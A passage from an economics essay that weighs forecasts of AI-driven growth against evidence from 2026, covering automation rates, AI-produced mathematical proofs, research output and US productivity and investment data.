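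growth in income per person = baseline growth + x ÷ (1 − σ)

where x is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. As machines take over tasks, people concentrate on the rest and get more of each done. The table assumes baseline growth of 0.5 percent a year.

| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Growth if σ = 0 | Growth if σ = 0.3 | Growth if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
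| 1.7% (private business since 1950) | 2.2% | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| 4.2% (computer industry, 1987–2017) | 4.7% | 6.5% | 8.9% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 14.8% | 20.5% |
| 20% | 20.5% | 29.1% | 40.5% |

Even if tasks can't replace each other at all, automating a tenth of the remaining human work every year would produce annual growth of more than 10 percent. Raising σ, which measures how easily tasks can replace each other, from zero to one half at most doubles the growth rate. The automation rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 percent a year to 20 or more, so the disagreement between the two sides depends on it more than on any other measurable quantity. σ matters more within a single field, such as AI software, where it determines how far research can go before more chips are needed.

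Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, which would require an automation rate of about 20 percent. The forecast depends on robots being able to do general work as well as a typical person by around 2030. Jones and Tonetti think people will probably still do some tasks for several more decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a confused patient with dementia through the night. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will do better than people at whichever of these tasks growth requires. The main evidence is how quickly AI has improved at tasks on a computer, and it is much less certain that physical work will follow the same pattern. Charles Jones cites self-driving cars as a warning, because they were still spreading slowly more than twenty years after completing a 2005 desert race organised by the American defence research agency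 DARPA.

Neither side has good current data on the automation rate. Jones and Tonetti's figures for private business end in 2023, and those for most individual industries end in 2017, before AI could do much of the work in dispute. Economists could learn more by recording every year whether people or machines do each task on a fixed list, in laboratories as well as in ordinary workplaces.

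## Has AI raised research output or growth so far?

AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics in 2026, and scientists who use AI publish more papers than those who don't. The evidence that AI has raised economic growth is much weaker. Output per hour in the United States has risen faster since late 2022, but Federal Reserve economists attribute little of the increase to AI.

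Nobody has measured how much research AI does. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million copies of a leading model at once, compared with roughly ten million human researchers worldwide. Many of those copies will answer customers' questions or write ordinary software instead of doing research. The price of a given level of AI performance has also fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, slightly faster than the tenfold fall that MacAskill and Moorhouse projected. The potential research force is therefore growing about as fast as the optimistic forecasts require, but nobody knows what share of it does research.

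### The proofs of 2026

Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that no language model had solved even a moderately famous open math problem until May 2026. The next six months went as follows.

| Date in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI resolves the Erdős unit distance conjecture |
| July | OpenAI proves the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks more than fifty years old |
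| September | OpenAI solves the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations for fluid flow |
| October | OpenAI releases 706 results at once |
| 20 November | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proves the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude |
| 24 November | OpenAI releases solutions to several problems in optimisation and combinatorics |

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns a function that describes how often prime numbers occur. Alpöge published his proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

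The November results in optimisation concern linear programming, which companies use for tasks such as finding the cheapest delivery schedule. Existing methods were guaranteed to finish in a reasonable time, but the guaranteed number of steps grew with the number of digits in the data. OpenAI's new algorithm is strongly polynomial, which means its guaranteed number of steps depends only on the number of variables and constraints.

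The second result disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The possible solutions to a linear programme form a many-sided solid, and the widely used simplex method moves along its edges from corner to corner until it reaches the best one. The conjecture held that a fairly short path always exists. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls running open online collaborations on this problem in 2010 and on the sunflower conjecture, which concerns families of sets, in 2015–16. Neither group succeeded, but OpenAI released solutions to both problems on the same day.

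The Navier–Stokes proof has the best public record of the effort involved. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI started with about 100 AI agents and increased the number to as many as 10,000, which worked for about 88 hours. That is at most 880,000 hours of work, as many as 440 people work in a year, though an hour of an agent's work may be worth more or less than an hour of a person's. The computing cost millions of dollars. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says the question had been open for about 90 years.

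OpenAI had tried the system on all six unsolved Millennium problems, which each carry a $1 million prize, and it solved one. "We didn't expect it to solve any," one of the company's researchers said. Successes like this don't show whether mathematical ideas have become easier to find, because the effort has also risen enormously. To measure research productivity, economists would need to know how much computing power went into every attempt, including the failures, and how hard each problem was.

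The proofs also give some evidence of duplicated work. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had spent nearly a year on problems closely related to Navier–Stokes before OpenAI announced its solution, and they published a stronger result in November. Alessandro Maria Masullo had meanwhile drafted a 900-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI, which mathematicians are still checking. Famous problems attract more competition, so duplication is probably less common among the hundreds of lesser-known results.

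### Why mathematics came first

Mathematics needs no laboratory, patients or factory, so few weak links hold AI back there. Testing is also quick. Checking the Navier–Stokes proof in Lean took 17 hours. A computer can check millions of attempted steps without a person reading them, so AI systems can learn from their failures and discard wrong answers with little effort.

AI companies also invest heavily in pure mathematics to measure their models' ability to reason (Howlett, 2026, *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*). Mathematics may therefore be ahead of other subjects partly because companies used more computing power on it. Theoretical chemistry, for example, might also have advanced faster if they had devoted as much to it.

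Important theorems often have little immediate economic value. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts says the Hirsch result has limited practical relevance. She explains that the smallest solid in the disproof has so many dimensions that writing out the number would take ten billion billion zeros. Real software also departs from the textbook simplex method, using tricks that the conjecture doesn't cover. Similarly, engineers have long used the Navier–Stokes equations to design aircraft without knowing whether solutions can break down.

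Some of the results could eventually be more useful. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow 2026) lists 73 of the October papers under theoretical computer science, including one on a faster way to multiply large matrices, the operation that takes up most of the computing in AI. But earlier record-setting methods were too cumbersome to use on matrices of any realistic size.

### Drugs, materials and chips

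No other field has had a year like this, but AI has clearly changed some laboratory research. AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind system, predicts the shapes of proteins, which scientists previously had to work out by experiment. *Bridging Distant Ideas* summarises a study by Hill and Stein (2026) that compared proteins whose structures were already known with proteins whose structures were not. After AlphaFold2 appeared, basic research on the proteins without known structures increased relative to the others. This comparison is fairly convincing because it doesn't depend on which scientists chose to use AI. But it measures what scientists choose to study, and new medicines could take many more years.

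The same review reports that AI speeds up drug discovery most for drugs of medium novelty, and at companies that know enough about the field to rule out false leads. AI helps less with very familiar drugs because there is little left to discover, and with very unfamiliar ones because it has little data to learn from. The two studies behind this finding date from 2021 and 2024, so they are weak evidence about current systems. In materials science, AI has proposed far more candidates than laboratories have tested.

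There seem to be no comparable measurements for chip design. This is a serious gap because the models in which automated research accelerates itself depend heavily on chips. A useful study would compare design teams with and without AI and measure how much better their chips were for the same research effort, rather than how quickly they finished their designs.

### More papers, but how much more knowledge?

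STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 meetings. It lists 1,665 for 2027, even though the organisers limited each author to five. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the organisers say AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding them. Submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, rose from 12,000 to 20,000 and then to 60,000 in two years.

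These figures count submissions, so they can't show how many of the extra papers are good. Some may contain advances that their authors couldn't have made without AI. But people still have to read the papers and decide which matter, and the number of experts who can do this hasn't doubled. STOC now requires each submission to include a video of an author explaining the work.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results of the largest study of AI use in science, which covers 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers as those who don't and receive 4.84 times as many citations. But AI use reduces the range of topics scientists study by 4.63 percent and engagement between scientists by 22 percent, as work moves towards subjects with plenty of data.

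The threefold difference can't be read as AI's effect on a scientist's output, because laboratories with more money, staff and data are more likely to use AI and would probably publish more anyway. If AI users were already publishing twice as many papers as other scientists, AI would have raised their output by only about half. The data also go back to 1980, so much of the AI in the study must be older machine learning rather than systems that can write or reason.

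Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) looked specifically at language models, using 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted before journal review. Output rose by 24 to 89 percent, depending on the field and the author's background. It rose most in the social sciences and humanities and among authors whose first language isn't English, which suggests that AI mainly saved time on writing. Kusumegi and colleagues also found that complex language, once a sign of a better paper, is a sign of a weaker one among papers written with AI.

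Castellacci and colleagues conclude that novelty and breakthroughs have not risen in line with the number of papers. But the studies they cite for this date from 2011, 2020 and 2023 and describe a pattern that existed before scientists used language models, so these studies can't show whether AI has since made science more or less original. The mathematical results of 2026 suggest that AI can produce breakthroughs in at least one field.

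AI has also created extra work for reviewers. An audit of 2.5 million medical papers found one invented reference for every 277 papers in early 2026, compared with one for every 2,828 in 2023. Another study found that leading models from four companies tend to make the same mistakes in chemistry and physics, with correlations above 0.8. Using one company's model to check another's may therefore catch fewer errors than hoped. These shared mistakes are also a reason to expect that AI researchers built by different companies will duplicate each other's work.

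### Has AI sped up AI research?

AI companies say their models speed up their own research, but outsiders have few ways to check how much. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) points out that forecasters rely on indirect measures, such as computing power or the length of the tasks models can complete. Test tasks leave out much of a researcher's job, such as coordinating five projects with no clear measure of success.

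Epoch AI therefore divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far AI had automated each one. Zero means AI adds nothing, three means it does large parts of the task under close direction, and five means it works with little or no human involvement. The ratings are subjective, but repeating them every year would give economists something close to the automation rate they need, although a simple average would hide any tasks that hold back the rest.

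Researchers' own impressions of how much AI speeds them up are a poor substitute for measurement. In METR's randomised trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. AI has improved so much since then that the slowdown is probably out of date, but the trial still shows that people can badly misjudge their own speed.

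Another approach is to check whether AI progress itself has accelerated. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) cites one estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year. In the simplest version of the idea production function, an overnight doubling of research effort would raise this to nine times a year, which should be visible. A 20 percent increase in effort would raise it only to about 3.7 times, a change well within the disagreement between existing estimates. Companies have also added computing power and staff, so even a clear acceleration would not prove that AI caused it.

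Adding AI researchers also helps only if they can divide up the work. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Trammell argues that progress could stall even with millions of them, because somebody has to split problems into parts and combine the results. The Navier–Stokes agents exchanged 2.7 million messages in under four days, so thousands of them can evidently cooperate on a single proof. Building a new AI model may be harder to divide up, since many experiments depend on earlier results.

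### Productivity since 2022

Cakir Melek and Miller report in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (2026) that American output per hour has risen well above its pre-pandemic trend since late 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT at about the same time, in November 2022, but few companies can have used it well enough to raise national productivity straight away. Carollo and colleagues think most of the pickup reflects forces that were at work before generative AI spread.

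The figures for individual years have been unreliable. Early in 2026, The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* put productivity growth in 2025 at about 1.9 percent, slightly below the long-run average. But in February, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported the view that growth had doubled in 2025 and that companies were starting to benefit from their investment in AI. After a large upward revision to the data, Imas changed his mind and saw signs of gains from AI (*What is the impact of AI on productivity?*).

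A different measure, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's estimate of TFP growth, shows almost no improvement. It removes the effect of working existing staff and machines harder. By this measure, TFP rose only 0.07 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour rose about 2.5 percent. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* treats the contrast as evidence against a technology boom. The contrast overstates that case, because output per hour, unlike TFP, also rises when workers get more equipment. A single year of TFP growth is also very noisy. Still, TFP growth this low would be surprising if AI had already made the whole economy much more productive.

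Data on individual industries suggest that AI has had a small effect on productivity. Cakir Melek and Miller found that a few industries account for most of the productivity gains since late 2022. Productivity grew faster in industries that used more AI, but this explained little of the overall pickup. Industries that adopt AI early may also have been improving faster for other reasons.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed American executives and found that AI use was widespread but shallow. The executives reported larger gains than the researchers could measure. The gains seemed to come mainly from new products and higher demand rather than lower costs, as one would expect if AI is starting to help companies innovate.

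### The investment boom

AI has a clearer effect on spending. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate what American GDP would have been if spending on data centres and their equipment had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, the extra spending had reached 1.3 percent of GDP but had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. About three quarters of the extra spending went on imports, which add to other countries' output.

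Share prices rose with the boom, which made people richer, and they spent some of the gains. Furman estimates that AI raised GDP by about 0.6 percent, including this effect. Most of that increase would disappear if the boom ended and share prices fell. Faster growth from new ideas would be more durable, because the knowledge would remain after a fall in share prices.

Furman's calculation leaves out any increase in productivity from using AI, so it can't show whether there has been one. He believes a small increase has begun, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

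The national accounts also miss some of what the AI industry produces. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) gives a simplified example. Nvidia, the American chip designer, pays a Taiwanese factory $10,000 to make a chip and sells it to a foreign server maker for $40,000. An American data centre then buys the finished product for $50,000. Statisticians subtract the full $50,000 from GDP as an import but don't record Nvidia's $30,000 contribution as an export, so GDP leaves out the American value in the chip.

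Epoch AI estimates that this lowered measured growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the past year. If Nvidia's profits kept growing at the same rate, the gap could approach two points a year by the end of 2028. Correcting the gap would also raise measured output per hour, and some of the missing value is a return on chip research. But Nvidia's profits also reflect the scarcity of its chips. They show what companies will pay for AI hardware, not how much the hardware has contributed to the rest of the economy.

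The output of AI systems is harder still to value. Marginal Revolution's *AI in gdp* (2026), summarizing work by Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey, puts American AI production at about $250 billion in 2025, less than 1 percent of GDP. Adjusted for quality, that production was growing by roughly 2,600 percent a year. Much of the growth comes from falling costs, which let the same budget buy many times as much AI work. How much richer this makes people depends on what they use the extra work for, because additional drafts of the same report, for example, are worth less than the first.

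### How long earlier technologies took

Earlier technologies also took a long time to raise productivity. To benefit from electricity, factories had to replace a central steam engine with many small electric motors and rearrange their buildings and work around them. Rinehart (2026), drawing on Paul David's history of electrification, told a Senate committee that this transition began in the United States in the late nineteenth century and wasn't complete until the 1940s. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth picked up about eight years later. Fortune (2026) applies his remark to AI.

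Companies often have to retrain staff and redesign their work before a new technology makes them more productive. Statisticians count the cost of that effort but not the know-how it creates, so measured productivity can dip before it rises. Economists call this pattern the J-curve. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, describe the usual order as better and cheaper technology first, then adoption, then higher national productivity. Four years after ChatGPT's release, the first stage is well advanced and adoption has begun.

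AI could spread faster than electricity did, because companies can use it through computers they already own. Gains from research would still take longer to appear than gains from using AI in existing jobs. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that increases in public research took at least eight years to have a clear effect on productivity. If AI-made discoveries follow the same timetable, discoveries made in 2026 will not show up in the growth figures before 2034.

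### Which explanations fit the record?

Economists can't yet use growth figures to choose between the explanations for flat growth. Suppose AI had doubled the world's research effort two years ago, every new idea had raised productivity at once, and technology had been growing by 1 percent a year. Technology would now be 1.9 percent ahead of its old path with β at 3.1 and no duplication, and 2.0 percent ahead under Romer's equation. Economists can't measure TFP accurately enough to detect that difference. Even after ten years, technology would be only about 8 percent ahead in the first case and 10 percent ahead in the second.

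The discoveries are slightly more informative. A shortage of solvable problems can't have been what held mathematicians back, because so many old ones were solved within six months. There may have been too few researchers, or no one person may have known enough of the relevant mathematics. Both possibilities are compatible with ideas getting harder to find, since AI supplied both far more effort and broader knowledge of the subject.

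The contrast between mathematics and medicine could mean that experiments and other weak links limit research, or only that AI became good at mathematics first and other sciences are a few years behind. Shallow adoption by companies fits the view that the economy is slow to use new ideas, but every major technology has started that way, including those that later raised growth.
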